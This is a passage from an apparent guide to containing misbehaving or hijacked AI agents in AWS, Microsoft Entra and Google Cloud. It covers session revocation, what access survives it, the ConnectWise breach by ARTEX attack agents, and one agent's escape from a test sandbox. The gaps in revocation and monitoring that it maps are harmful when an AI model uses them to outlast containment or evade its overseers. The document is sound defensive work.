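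Microsoft gives no figures, and whether the burden is minor depends on who gets the call. A message to the agent's owner takes a few minutes to read. An hour-long call at 3 a.m. with the commander, a lawyer and two executives takes four hours of senior staff time and leaves all four less effective the next day. Pellworth could tolerate even that with one agent and a false alarm every six weeks, but with hundreds of agents the calls would come every day, and the commander would probably start to ignore them.

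Blame can make this problem worse. If a manager criticises an analyst for stopping the refund agent unnecessarily, the analyst will ask permission next time, even for a stop within her own limit. Pellworth therefore protects both people who escalate and people who make a reasonable stop within their powers.

To reduce unnecessary calls, Pellworth changes its escalation triggers. Each month the team counts how many decisions went to the commander and how many needed the commander's authority. If only 2 of 40 needed it, the analyst's limit may be too low, or some of the calls should have been notifications. The team also looks for events that someone should have escalated but didn't, because the count misses them and tracking only unnecessary calls would gradually teach analysts not to escalate.

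## Revoking sessions and what revocation leaves in place

Stopping its program is the quickest way to interrupt Pellworth's storage agent, but that leaves the agent's access in place. The session's temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, so anyone who has copied them can keep using them. AWS lists stopping the program without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions.

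Revocation makes credentials unusable before they expire. AWS checks a session's permissions on every request, so a new rule that denies everything also applies to sessions that are already running. The credentials still exist, but AWS refuses every request that uses them.

### Three sessions and one cut-off

In the AWS console, a responder opens the role and presses "Revoke active sessions". According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this attaches a policy named `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` to the role. If Pellworth's analyst presses the button at 14:09:00, the policy looks like this:

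```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T14:09:30Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The policy denies every action on every resource for credentials that AWS issued before 14:09:30. AWS sets this cut-off about 30 seconds after the button press to cover sessions that start or renew before the policy takes effect.

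Suppose that Pellworth, against its own record for this role, has let a second agent use it to write storage reports. Three sessions then meet the rule:

| Session | Issued | AWS's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 8841, which is deleting backups | 13:58 | Denied | The deletions stop |
| Run 8842, a restart of the same agent | 14:12 | Allowed | The deletions can start again |
| The report agent | 13:40 | Denied | The report fails until the agent gets new credentials |

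The rule checks only the time AWS issued the credentials, so it stops an agent that did nothing wrong and allows a new run with the same loosely worded instruction. Revoking sessions again moves the cut-off forward, but that doesn't help for long if a scheduler restarts the agent every few minutes.

The report agent may also be down for longer than the analyst expects. The AWS command line caches credentials until they expire, so a program that relies on it can keep sending the denied credentials until someone clears the cache.

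A deny rule without a time condition usually works better for a misbehaving agent. AWS recommends containing agents this way, by attaching a policy that denies everything while keeping the role so that investigators can examine it. The agent can still start new sessions, but they have no permissions. The time-based rule is more useful when a thief has copied the credentials of an agent that is working properly, because the agent can resume work with new credentials.

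To press the button, the analyst needs the `PutRolePolicy` permission for that role, and it's better to check that she has it before an incident.

The button doesn't work on every role. AWS can't revoke sessions of service-linked roles, which its own services use. Roles that a company creates through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff, need a different procedure. Coding agents may be using these Identity Center roles, because an agent like the one on Maria's laptop may be using her staff sign-in.

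AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* gives the order for a company whose staff accounts are in Identity Center itself:

1. Add Maria's user ID to a deny rule that covers the company's accounts. Her agent loses access at this point.
2. Remove all her role assignments, so that neither she nor the agent can take on another role.
3. Delete her active sign-in session.
4. Disable her user account.

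The order matters because disabling Maria first wouldn't stop her agent from taking on new roles while her sign-in session was active. It would also prevent the responder from ending that session in the console until someone re-enabled her account. AWS says to keep the deny rule for at least 12 hours, because any role session still active when the rule is removed would regain its permissions.

### Choosing how much to block

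A deny rule can cover anything from one session to a whole organisation.

| Scope | Where the rule goes | Condition keys | Work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The role's policy | `aws:userid` or `aws:SourceIdentity` | One run of one agent, if its name is unique |
| One role | The role's policy | `aws:TokenIssueTime` for older sessions, or no condition to block everything | Every agent, person and program that uses the role |
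| One account | A service control policy on the account | `aws:TokenIssueTime`, with `aws:PrincipalTag` to limit it to agents | All older sessions in the account, or all those with the agent tag |
| Whole organisation | A service control policy on the organisation | The same keys, or `aws:userid` and `aws:PrincipalArn` for named sessions and roles | The same work in every account except the management account |

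A session's `aws:userid` value combines the role's unique ID with the session's name, for example `AROAXROLE1:cleanup-run-8841`. Each run at Pellworth has its own session name, so the rule blocks only one run.

But a session name can easily change. The agent's next run is called `cleanup-run-8842`, and a program that uses one role to take on another can choose a new name for the second session. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* recommends no single key for every case, but `aws:SourceIdentity` avoids this problem. The program sets this label when it takes on the role, nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over to any further role. It only helps if the program set it before the incident.

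An account-wide rule is much more disruptive. At Pellworth it would stop the engineers' older sessions and could take down the parcel-tracking website, which also uses roles. Limiting the rule to roles tagged as agent roles would spare the website, but it would miss coding agents that run under a developer's role.

An organisation-wide rule makes sense when one identity can reach many accounts. In an AWS example, a single service control policy blocks two named users in every member account. Such policies don't apply to the management account, which controls the organisation, so the responder has to add the same rule to the roles there separately. Because of this exemption, someone in the management account can remove a badly written rule that locks out the responders too.

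At any scope, the rule should explicitly deny access, because removing the role's permissions may not be enough. Some resources have their own policies. If a file store's policy lets the storage role read it, the role can still read it after someone deletes the role's read permission, unless an explicit deny overrides the file store's policy.

### How long the rule takes to work

AWS gives two figures for the delay, neither of which is a measurement. Its revocation button allows for about 30 seconds, while its general guidance says policy updates might take "a few minutes" to take effect.

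By 14:09, seven minutes after its first deletion, the storage agent has deleted 238 backups and has 102 left. If the revocation rule takes effect in 30 seconds, the agent deletes 17 more and Pellworth keeps 85. If it takes three minutes, the agent deletes all 102.

Pellworth can measure the delay in its test account. A small program reads a harmless file once a second, a responder revokes its session, and the program records when AWS first denies a read. The slowest result matters more than the average. Even if all 20 trials finish within a minute, up to 15% of revocations could take longer, by the rule of thumb used for baselines.

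The delay is another reason to halt the program as well as revoke the role's access, since halting works immediately.

### Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

Microsoft Entra ID, which handles sign-ins for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud, relies more on access tokens. An access token is a signed pass that a service can accept until it expires without asking Entra again. People also get a refresh token, which their software uses to fetch new access tokens. *Microsoft Teams Token Replay Attack* (Sharma) gives the command that invalidates a user's sessions and refresh tokens. Access tokens already issued can still work, by default for 60 to 90 minutes.

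Some Microsoft services check for revocation before an access token expires, but a company should test whether the service its agent uses does so. Agents often sign in as an application instead of a person. Disabling the application stops new sign-ins, but existing access tokens may still work. For Azure resources, the responder should also remove the agent's role assignments, which Azure checks separately from the token.

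On Google Cloud, an agent usually runs as a service account, an identity for programs. If the agent uses a stored key, deleting the key stops it from getting new tokens with that key but doesn't cancel the ones it already has. Disabling the service account stops the agent from getting new tokens and cancels its existing ones.

| Provider | What the responder does | What stops | What stays valid | For how long |
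|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Adds a deny rule | Every session the rule covers | Those sessions, until the rule takes effect | Possibly a few minutes |
| Microsoft Entra | Disables the application | New sign-ins | Existing access tokens | 60 to 90 minutes by default |
| Google Cloud | Deletes a service account's key | New tokens from that key | Existing access tokens | One hour by default, up to 12 if the company allows it |
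| Google Cloud | Disables the service account | New and existing tokens | Existing tokens, until the change takes effect | Usually minutes |

An agent making 34 deletions a minute can make 2,040 more if its token keeps working for another hour.

AWS credentials can last longer than any of these tokens if nobody revokes them. A role session lasts one hour by default and at most 12, and some other temporary credentials last up to 36 hours. Shorter sessions limit the damage if a deny rule misses one, but need renewing more often.

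### What survives

A successful revocation stops the sessions that the rule covers. Anything the agent or an attacker set up beforehand may still work.

| What survives | Why the role's deny rule misses it | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term access keys | They belong to a user, and have no issue time for the rule to check | Disable the keys |
| New users, roles and applications | They are separate identities | Search the log for what the role created, then disable it |
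| Sessions in a second role | The rule applies only to the first role | Revoke the second role's sessions, or block the source identity everywhere |
| Running jobs | A virtual machine or export job may use its own role | Stop the job and revoke that role |
| Delegated agents | An agent that received part of the task has its own program and role | Stop it and revoke its access too |
| Access outside AWS | AWS doesn't control a GitHub token, for example | Revoke it with the other provider |
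| Copied data | Reading a copy needs no access to the account | Replace any passwords or keys in it and warn those affected |

The one-hour limit on sessions in a second role may not help if that role can assume other roles. A program could then keep renewing its access without returning to the role that Pellworth blocked.

Some AWS services also issue their own credentials. In the forum thread *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a user describes getting one-hour credentials for a set of files through S3 Access Grants, a permission service for Amazon's file storage. The user then deleted the grant and revoked the sessions of the role that had requested access, but could still read the files until the hour was up.

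One explanation is that S3 Access Grants issues its credentials from another role, the one registered for that storage location, which the user's deny rule didn't cover. This is simpler than the explanation one person gave in reply, a slow update or a wrongly set cut-off time. Both people who replied suggest blocking access in the bucket policy, which is sound advice because AWS checks that policy whenever someone tries to read a file.

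Fixing a security flaw doesn't cancel stolen keys either. Microsoft fixed a flaw in an Azure service on 19 November 2026, according to *Latest Advisories* (2026) from the software company ConnectWise. Someone could already have copied keys from the service, so ConnectWise replaced its customers' keys as a precaution.

Narrow permissions can prevent some of this. Microsoft (2026) described an attacker who had taken over several user accounts and tried to add credentials to an application. Those credentials would have kept working after the company recovered the accounts, but the attempt failed because the attacker lacked the necessary permissions. An agent that can't create keys or identities leaves much less behind for responders to find.

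### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells software to the IT firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. Each customer has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud, and grants the backup application wide access to it. One ConnectWise credential worked in all of these tenants.

In October 2026 an attacker used that credential in an attack that Microsoft attributed to Storm-0940, a group it links to China. The group used a penetration-testing tool called ARTEX to run AI agents. It tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants at up to 2,900 attempts a minute, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). Most attempts failed, but the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to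 at least 162 tenants and later found more than 300 with successful sign-ins from the attacker's address.

Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that in one tenant, a few hours before the main wave of sign-ins on 15 October, another ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator. Within about five minutes, it added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications, one of which belonged to Huntress.

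ConnectWise disabled seven of its application identities at 07:00 UTC on 17 October, almost 49 hours after the main wave began. This stopped new sign-ins through those identities but didn't affect the credentials valid until 2028, because they belonged to other companies' applications. Huntress had to find and remove the credential on its own application.

ConnectWise said that disabling its applications didn't reverse earlier changes in a tenant, and that access tokens already issued might remain usable until they expired. It also said it had no access to customers' logs and couldn't tell which tenants the attacker had changed. It reported no successful attacks since the shutdown, but this covered only the systems it monitored, which didn't include its customers' tenants.

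ConnectWise's early statements are harder to rely on. On 16 October it said containment measures were in place, but it did not disable the seven identities until 13 hours later. It later said it had discovered the problem on 14 October, whereas ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* gives 16 October. If ConnectWise's date is right, it knew something was wrong before the main wave began.

Customers therefore had to check their own tenants, and the evidence was confusing. In roughly 50 organisations, ConnectWise applications had given themselves administrator roles, which looks like an attack. Huntress thought ConnectWise's own automation was the more likely cause because the software signature matched, but ConnectWise hadn't confirmed this.

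It is unclear how many customers still had an intruder after the shutdown. ITPro reports that in two tenants, Huntress saw the application make itself an administrator and then add credentials elsewhere. Microsoft said the group had gained lasting high-level access at "many organizations", according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. But Microsoft was describing the whole campaign, which also targeted organisations with no connection to ConnectWise.

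The shutdown also left customers without backups or restores from 17 October until at least 28 October, when ConnectWise began to bring the service back through a new application. Each customer had to approve the new application and then check that backups were running again.

Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* argues that large customers should ask suppliers to rehearse a disconnection, in which the customer cuts the supplier off and tests whether existing tokens, newly added credentials and administrator roles still work. The article relies on a single case and doesn't estimate what such drills would cost. Still, a customer could run a small version alone by disabling a supplier's application in a test tenant and checking which parts of its access still work.

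Pellworth would face the same problem if an outside company ran one of its agents. That company could stop the agent and cancel its credentials, but only Pellworth could see what the agent had created in Pellworth's accounts.

### Whether to save evidence first

AWS recommends saving a copy of an agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then denying the agent's role all access, then alerting the systems that depend on the agent. Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel.

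The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because saving a copy is only a small part of an investigation. But the storage agent keeps deleting backups during the copying, about 11 more if it takes 20 seconds and 68 if it takes two minutes.

Pellworth can often avoid the choice. Revoking the role's access doesn't erase the agent's memory, because the program keeps running and only its requests to AWS fail. The analyst can revoke access, copy the memory and then stop the program. For this to work:

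- The copying tool needs its own role, because the deny rule would stop the agent from saving anything to AWS storage.
- The program must not exit or clear its memory when AWS refuses a request. Some programs do, so Pellworth should test each one.
- Someone has to block the agent's network access if it can do harm outside AWS, such as by sending email.

If the program fails that test, AWS's order is right when the harm has already ended, or when the copy takes seconds and nothing permanent will happen in that time. Microsoft's order is right when an agent is deleting the only copies of data or sending customer records to an outsider. With that order, the team may lose the agent's memory but should still have the cloud logs.

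Revocation is harder when a suspected thief has several ways in, because blocking one may prompt the thief to use another. If no harm is happening yet, it can make sense for the responder to spend a few minutes listing them all, then block them at the same time. This is risky because the responder may miss some and the thief may act first.

Saving logs is less urgent than saving memory, because revoking access doesn't delete logs, but they do expire. ConnectWise warned customers that Entra normally keeps sign-in and audit records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on the main paid plans. Records from 13 October, when the attacker's address first appeared, would have expired on the free plan around 20 October, two days after ConnectWise published its detailed instructions.

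After the attack, Microsoft advised affected organisations to save these logs before making changes, according to Computer Crime Research Center. ConnectWise told customers to save them promptly but not to delay urgent containment to wait for an export. ConnectWise's advice is better while an application is still active, whereas Microsoft's suits the clean-up, when deleting an unauthorised credential could also remove details about it. Huntress similarly told administrators to disable the ConnectWise applications rather than delete them, iTnews reports in *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

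### Checking that access has ended

Pellworth doesn't treat an agent as cut off until someone has worked through this list:

1. **Try the old credentials.** From an isolated machine, use the agent's saved credentials for a harmless request, such as listing backups, in each region where the agent works. AWS should refuse every time.
2. **Search for later successes.** Look in CloudTrail for any request by the role that succeeded after the cut-off. Search again an hour later, because some records arrive late.
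3. **Find what the role created.** List every user, role, access key and permission change it made, starting well before the first suspicious event. Repeat the search for each new identity.
4. **Follow it into other roles.** Check whether the role took on any others and what those sessions did.
5. **Look for work that is still running.** This includes virtual machines, scheduled scripts, data exports and other agents that received part of the task.
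6. **Check outside services.** Cancel the agent's tokens at GitHub and similar providers, then look in their logs for later use.
7. **Check suppliers' access directly.** A supplier's statement that it has disconnected isn't enough. Look for changes in Pellworth's own accounts.
8. **Write down what the logs can't show.** If nobody had switched on data events, for example, a search that finds no file reads proves nothing about them.
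9. **Keep the deny rule until the old sessions have expired.** For role sessions, that means at least 12 hours. AWS also recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return.

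## Which containment steps can run without a person

Pellworth's analyst is allowed to stop the storage agent without approval, but the agent has finished deleting by the time she opens the alert. The argument for letting software act first is that harm can finish before a person responds, and that a company can reverse some containment steps afterwards. If both are true, it seems that the reversible steps shouldn't wait for a person.

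The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Pellworth can restore an agent's permissions in a minute, but it can't give customers back the time they spent waiting for a refund. The argument needs a third premise, that acting early prevents more harm on average than unnecessary stops cause. Whether that is true depends on the alert, the agent and the step, and a company can estimate it.

### Five minutes from search to theft

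The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from an attacker's agent. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, the tool from the ConnectWise case, to search GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords that programs use. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) gives the order of events in one intrusion:

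1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found a leaked secret.
2. It signed in to Microsoft Entra ID as the application that the secret belonged to.
3. It sent a batch of requests to Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. These failed because they used the wrong version of the interface.
4. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the correct version.

The agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching GitHub. The victim had less time than that to respond, because its logs would have shown nothing until the agent signed in. Even an analyst with a good response time of fifteen minutes would have been too late to prevent the theft.

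An automatic rule might have been too late as well. The failed requests gave only 28 seconds' warning before the successful ones. If Azure's logs had taken five minutes to arrive, as AWS's do on average, no rule that reads them could have prevented the first theft. A rule could still have limited how much the agent took and given the victim a chance to replace the stolen secrets before anyone used them.

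Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was also a single case, not an average. Microsoft attributed the attack to agentic software in general and didn't name ARTEX, according to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes.

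The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives a longer time, with some intrusions going from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI took this figure from Microsoft, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, so it isn't independent confirmation. Three hours is enough for a person to respond if an alert reaches them early. An early alert is fairly likely because ARTEX's traffic is noisy, but the FBI warns that the tool's speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

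The first premise therefore holds for some incidents, which is enough for the argument. It also holds for companies' own agents, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Pellworth can slow its own agent or make it ask for approval, but it can only block an attacker's agent. When a secret leaks, the best time to block an attacker is before anyone uses the secret. GitHub scans public code for secrets and sends an alert when it finds one, and a company could have software disable the secret when the alert arrives. Deleting the secret from the code isn't enough. In a test by the security company GitGuardian, an ARTEX agent recovered an AWS key that a developer had removed in the change right after the one that added it.

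### When acting first is worth it

A company should act automatically when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

```
p × H  >  (1 − p) × C

p = chance that the alert is real
H = harm prevented by acting now instead of waiting for a person
C = cost of an unnecessary interruption
```

At the example rule's precision of 3.6%, there are about 27 false alarms for each correct alert (96.4 / 3.6 = 26.8), so the harm prevented must be about 27 times the harm an interruption causes. At 50% precision, the two only need to be equal. If the false-alarm chance falls to 1 in 100,000, precision rises to 79%, and the harm prevented only needs to be about a quarter of the harm an interruption causes.

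The earlier break-even calculation for the storage agent counted the cost of every stop. This one counts only unnecessary stops, because a person would have had to stop a harmful agent anyway. At low precision the results are close, with a break-even point of 28 times the cost of a stop in the earlier calculation and 27 times in this one.

The definition of *H* matters more. *H* includes only the harm a person would have been too late to prevent, which can be much less than the total harm. Suppose the storage agent's alert arrives when 120 of the 340 backups are left, the $100,000 of billing data is spread evenly among all 340, and an unnecessary stop costs $300. A person would arrive too late to save any of those 120.

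| Automatic step | Backups saved | Harm prevented | Multiple of the $300 cost | Worth it at 3.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the program at once | 120 | $35,300 | 118 | Yes |
| Revoke access, taking 30 seconds | 103 | $30,300 | 101 | Yes |
| Revoke access, taking three minutes | 18 | $5,300 | 18 | No |

The same alert can therefore justify one automatic step but not another. A company can't tell which row applies to it until it has measured its revocation delay.

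Stopping the refund agent unnecessarily costs $20,000, and a real incident loses $2,000 a minute. If the commander would decide within ten minutes, stopping the agent at once prevents at most $20,000 of harm, so it is justified only if the alert has at least a 50% chance of being real. Pellworth could instead hold only the refunds that go to new bank accounts. If that costs $200 in delays and still prevents the $20,000 loss, the harm prevented is 100 times the cost, so even a rule with 3.6% precision is good enough.

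### From slowing an agent to isolating an account

Pellworth ranks its containment steps by how much work they interrupt. Steps that interrupt more work need stronger evidence before software can take them without a person.

| Step | How it works | Evidence needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | The agent program spaces out its calls | One measurement outside its normal band | Harm continues slowly |
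| Read-only access | A deny rule blocks changes and deletions | A fixed limit crossed, or two unrelated signs | The agent can still read data and may send it elsewhere |
| Required approval | The program holds chosen actions until a person agrees | The same as for read-only access | A hurried person may approve without checking |
| Revocation | A deny rule blocks every request by the role | A forbidden action, use of a decoy credential, or requests missing from the agent's trace | Other identities, and anything the agent set up earlier |
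| Account isolation | A policy blocks almost everything in the account | Signs that several identities are compromised, confirmed by a person | Access to other accounts and outside services |

Slowing an agent can greatly reduce the damage it does before a person responds. If the storage agent's program drops to one deletion a minute after the fiftieth, it will have deleted only 65 backups when the responder opens the alert fifteen minutes later, compared with 340 at full speed. If the alert was false, the clean-up takes longer. Like any limit inside the agent program, the slowdown avoids the logging delay but fails if someone takes over the program. It also doesn't stop a thief who uses copied credentials, because the thief never runs the program. Required approval has the same weakness if only the program enforces it.

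The middle two steps could swap places for some agents. Read-only access suits the storage agent, because its deletions can wait a day. The refund agent would be useless with read-only access, so requiring approval disrupts it less. Read-only access also would not have prevented the harm in the Key Vault case, which came from reading. When Pellworth suspects data theft, it skips to revocation.

Revocation should be based on evidence that ordinary work rarely produces. A decoy credential is a fake key that no genuine program uses, so almost any attempt to use it deserves a response. Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX recommends decoys along with tarpits, which slow an attacker's connections. These measures reduced attack traffic and detected attacks precisely, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*. Decoys can still cause false alarms, for example when an authorised tester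 finds one.

Pellworth doesn't let software isolate its live account, because that would take down the parcel-tracking website too. Software could isolate an account that contains only one experimental agent, because that would disrupt little more than revoking the agent's role would.

On AWS, an alarm can start these steps through EventBridge. AWS recommends running them with a custom program if containment involves conditions or outside services, and with a runbook, a fixed list of steps in its Systems Manager service, if it is a series of well-defined steps. The runbook is the better choice for Pellworth because responders can also start it by hand, which lets them practise with the same runbook the automatic rule will use.

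### Circuit breakers and fallback paths

Stopping an agent also affects the work that depends on it. When Pellworth's refund agent loses access, the program that sends it refund requests might keep trying, fail with an error, or lose the requests. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that suspends an agent, or work that depends on it, when a limit is crossed. Here it stops the program from sending requests to an agent that can't handle them.

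AWS describes this for Step Functions, its service for running jobs with several steps. The containment sequence announces that it has cut off an agent, and the jobs that use the agent switch on their circuit breakers. Each job also has a catch state, a step that runs when another step fails. It detects that the agent is unavailable and sends the job down a fallback path. For a refund, the path might be:

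1. Check with the bank whether the payment has already gone out.
2. If it hasn't, put the request in a queue for staff.
3. Tell the customer that the refund will take another day.

The first step prevents a double payment if the agent lost access after paying the customer but before recording the payment. Giving each refund a unique number also helps if the bank refuses a second payment with the same number.

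A badly chosen fallback can spread the harm. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message manipulated the refund agent, passing the message to a second agent may manipulate that one too. A fallback that approves refunds automatically would be even worse. Some agents don't need a fallback. If the storage agent stops, the old backups stay where they are and cost a little more to store.

Once the agent is back, a common design lets one test request through and resumes normal traffic only if it succeeds. A successful test shows that the agent is available but not that it is safe.

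### When containment does more damage than the attacker

Robert Saul warns that stopping an agent can do more damage than the attacker, which seems to count against automation. But his colleagues at AWS list manual quarantine as a bad practice, because an affected agent may keep running for hours before a person quarantines it.

ConnectWise's shutdown shows that Saul's concern is realistic. Besides the backup service, the company suspended SaaS Security and Cloud Management as a precaution, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The shutdown was probably right, given how much access the stolen credential allowed, but customers lost services that they use partly for protection.

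Still, a person made that decision. Saul's objection applies to any stop that nobody has assessed, whether a person or software carries it out, and he recommends agreeing on the options and their consequences in advance. An automatic rule needs that preparation because, unlike a person, it can't improvise.

His warning does show that *C* in the decision rule is easy to underestimate. The owner of the storage agent may not know that the finance team reads its reports every morning. Pellworth can find out who relies on the agent by stopping it on a quiet day and seeing who complains. If nobody has done this, the automatic rule should only slow the agent.

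Companies already accept automatic containment when an account locks after several wrong passwords. The group behind the ConnectWise attack also tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, peaking at 2,900 attempts a minute. Tom's Hardware reports that lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts. The rest also failed, so the attack might have failed without the lockouts, but no analyst had to approve them.

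Anyone who knows an agent's limit can deliberately trigger its automatic containment, just as they could trigger a lockout. A competitor could get Pellworth's support agent stopped by flooding it with messages until it exceeded its limit on customer lookups. Counting lookups per customer as well as in total helps, because the rule can then block the person sending the messages and leave the agent running.

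### Refusing access at the data

Another objection is that even the fastest response comes too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that the service holding the data should refuse unauthorised requests without first working out whether the requester is a criminal. In its example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise drawings that belong to a Japanese customer. The vendor's account reads thousands of files legitimately, then requests one drawing that belongs to someone else. A volume limit would raise an alert about the legitimate work and miss the unauthorised request. A file service that checks each request against the vendor's assignment would refuse that request and let the rest of the work continue.

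Blocking an action outright is right wherever a company can say in advance what an agent must not do. Pellworth's storage agent should never delete billing backups, so AWS should refuse those deletions. A refusal doesn't have to wait for a log entry or an alert, and it doesn't interrupt the agent's other work.

But many harmful requests fall inside the boundary. If a thief stole the vendor's credentials and copied all the drawings the vendor was supposed to organise, the file service would allow every request. The Key Vault agent likewise had a valid secret for an application that could read the vault. A rule that accepted the application only from known network addresses might have stopped the agent, but someone would have had to write that rule beforehand. Detection and response are the only defences left against harm within the permitted access, and automatic steps reduce how much gets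 through.

Eurasia Review presents an argument without measurements, but it suggests a good test. A company sets up some harmless records, including a few outside a supplier's assignment. It then checks the service's own logs to confirm that every out-of-scope request fails and that the real task still finishes without long delays. Pellworth could run the same test on its own agents. Any out-of-scope request that succeeds would show where Pellworth currently depends on a fast response.

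### Incident response inside the agent

Researchers have also tried building the response into the agent itself, so it can act between steps. *AIR* (2026) adds response rules to the loop in which an agent chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result. The system checks the current state of the environment and the agent's recent steps for an incident. If it finds one, it guides the agent to contain and repair the damage with the agent's own tools, then writes a rule to block similar actions in future.

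The researchers tested this on three types of agent and report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing repeats. The approach appeals to Pellworth because it is fast. A check inside the loop could detect that the storage agent had deleted the only copy of a billing file, and have the agent look for another copy before it deleted anything else.

But a detection rate above 90% doesn't show that the system should act without a person, since the example rule also detects 90% of incidents. A company needs to know how often the check interrupts ordinary work over a period of months. The experiment also used research tasks rather than a company's live cloud account, where other agents and customers depend on the outcome.

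A more basic limit of the design is that the agent doing the repair is the one that just went wrong. If a hidden instruction has manipulated the agent, it may also affect the repair. The agent also can't contain a thief who uses its credentials elsewhere, and some harm, such as a sent email, can't be undone. Response inside the agent makes sense as an early layer for mistakes the agent can undo, with a deny rule outside the agent for everything else.

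### Bringing an agent back

Software can stop an agent without human approval, but restarting one should require it. AWS recommends approval by more than one person, and this should go through a runbook that leaves a record, so that nobody restarts the agent too early. At Pellworth, the two approvers are the agent's owner and a member of the security team who has no stake in the delayed work.

This makes unnecessary stops more disruptive. If an automatic rule revokes the refund agent's access at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep, a false alarm that took ten minutes to dismiss can keep the agent down until morning. Pellworth therefore requires two people only after a revocation or an account isolation, and one analyst can lift the lighter steps. For agents whose stops are disruptive, the second approver has to be on call, or *C* should include the hours of waiting.

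Before they approve, the two people check that the team has finished the revocation checklist and fixed the cause. They also run the agent 20 times in the test account on the task that went wrong, using a harmless copy of the same data. Twenty clean runs don't rule out an occasional failure.

The agent then comes back in stages, in roughly the reverse order of the containment steps:

1. It can list backups but not delete any, and someone compares its choices with its written purpose.
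2. It can delete backups that a person has approved.
3. It works alone at a reduced pace.
4. It returns to its normal limits.

The reduced pace also keeps the storage agent under its limit of 50 deletions an hour while it clears the backlog. After three days offline, it may have several times its usual number of backups to delete, and at full speed it would exceed the limit and be stopped again. Raising the limit for the day would avoid that, but it would remove a protection just when the agent is least trustworthy.

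AWS also recommends testing the containment procedure every quarter, including isolation, circuit breakers and evidence preservation. Isolation can fail. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its isolated test environment and taken customer data from one of WorkOS's internal applications. The researcher had not intended the agent to access that application.

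For its own drill, Pellworth runs a copy of the storage agent in the test account and has it delete 340 dummy backups at 34 a minute. The team counts how many are left when the deletions stop, and checks that the agent's memory was saved and that dependent jobs took their fallback path. The team then brings the agent back, which tests whether both approvers answer their phones. In every second drill the deletions are legitimate, so the team can replace the $300 guess for the cost of a false alarm with a measured figure.

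Four drills a year are too few to show that the procedure is reliable. Even if all four succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. The parts that need no people, such as the deny rule and the circuit breakers, can run every week in the test account at little cost. After a year without a failure, the upper limit on their failure rate would be about 6%.

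## How alerts and workload grow with the number of agents

The example rule raises a false alarm about every six weeks on one Pellworth agent and about every twelve minutes on 5,000 agents. The table multiplies the single-agent assumptions from the section on thresholds by the number of agents.

| Per day | 10 agents | 200 agents | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.24 | 4.8 | 120 |
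| Detected incidents | 0.009 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Precision | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Work, at 20 minutes per alert | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 41.5 hours |

The 20 minutes is an average, consistent with 15 minutes for each false alarm and about two and a half hours for each real one. With 10 agents, someone can check the alerts between other jobs, but with 5,000, the work fills more than five eight-hour shifts a day, even with only one rule per agent. Because many of Pellworth's agents run for only minutes, 5,000 refers to the number running at any given time.

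Precision, the share of alerts that are real, stays the same as the fleet grows because real and false alerts increase at the same rate. Axelsson's base-rate argument, that most alerts are false when incidents are rare, applies equally to one agent and to a whole fleet. One advantage of a larger fleet is that analysts see real alerts often enough to learn what they look like. At 10 agents, they see one about every 111 days, which is too seldom to learn from, while at 5,000 they see four or five a day.

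*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for detecting malicious commands. The models raised far more false alarms than the researchers expected, which the researchers later traced to the low base rate of malicious commands. The paper recommends accepting the extra false alarms and having analysts sift through them, since stricter models might miss real attacks. This works for Pellworth's first 10 agents, but whether it works for 5,000 depends on how long an alert waits for an analyst.

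### Waiting times near full capacity

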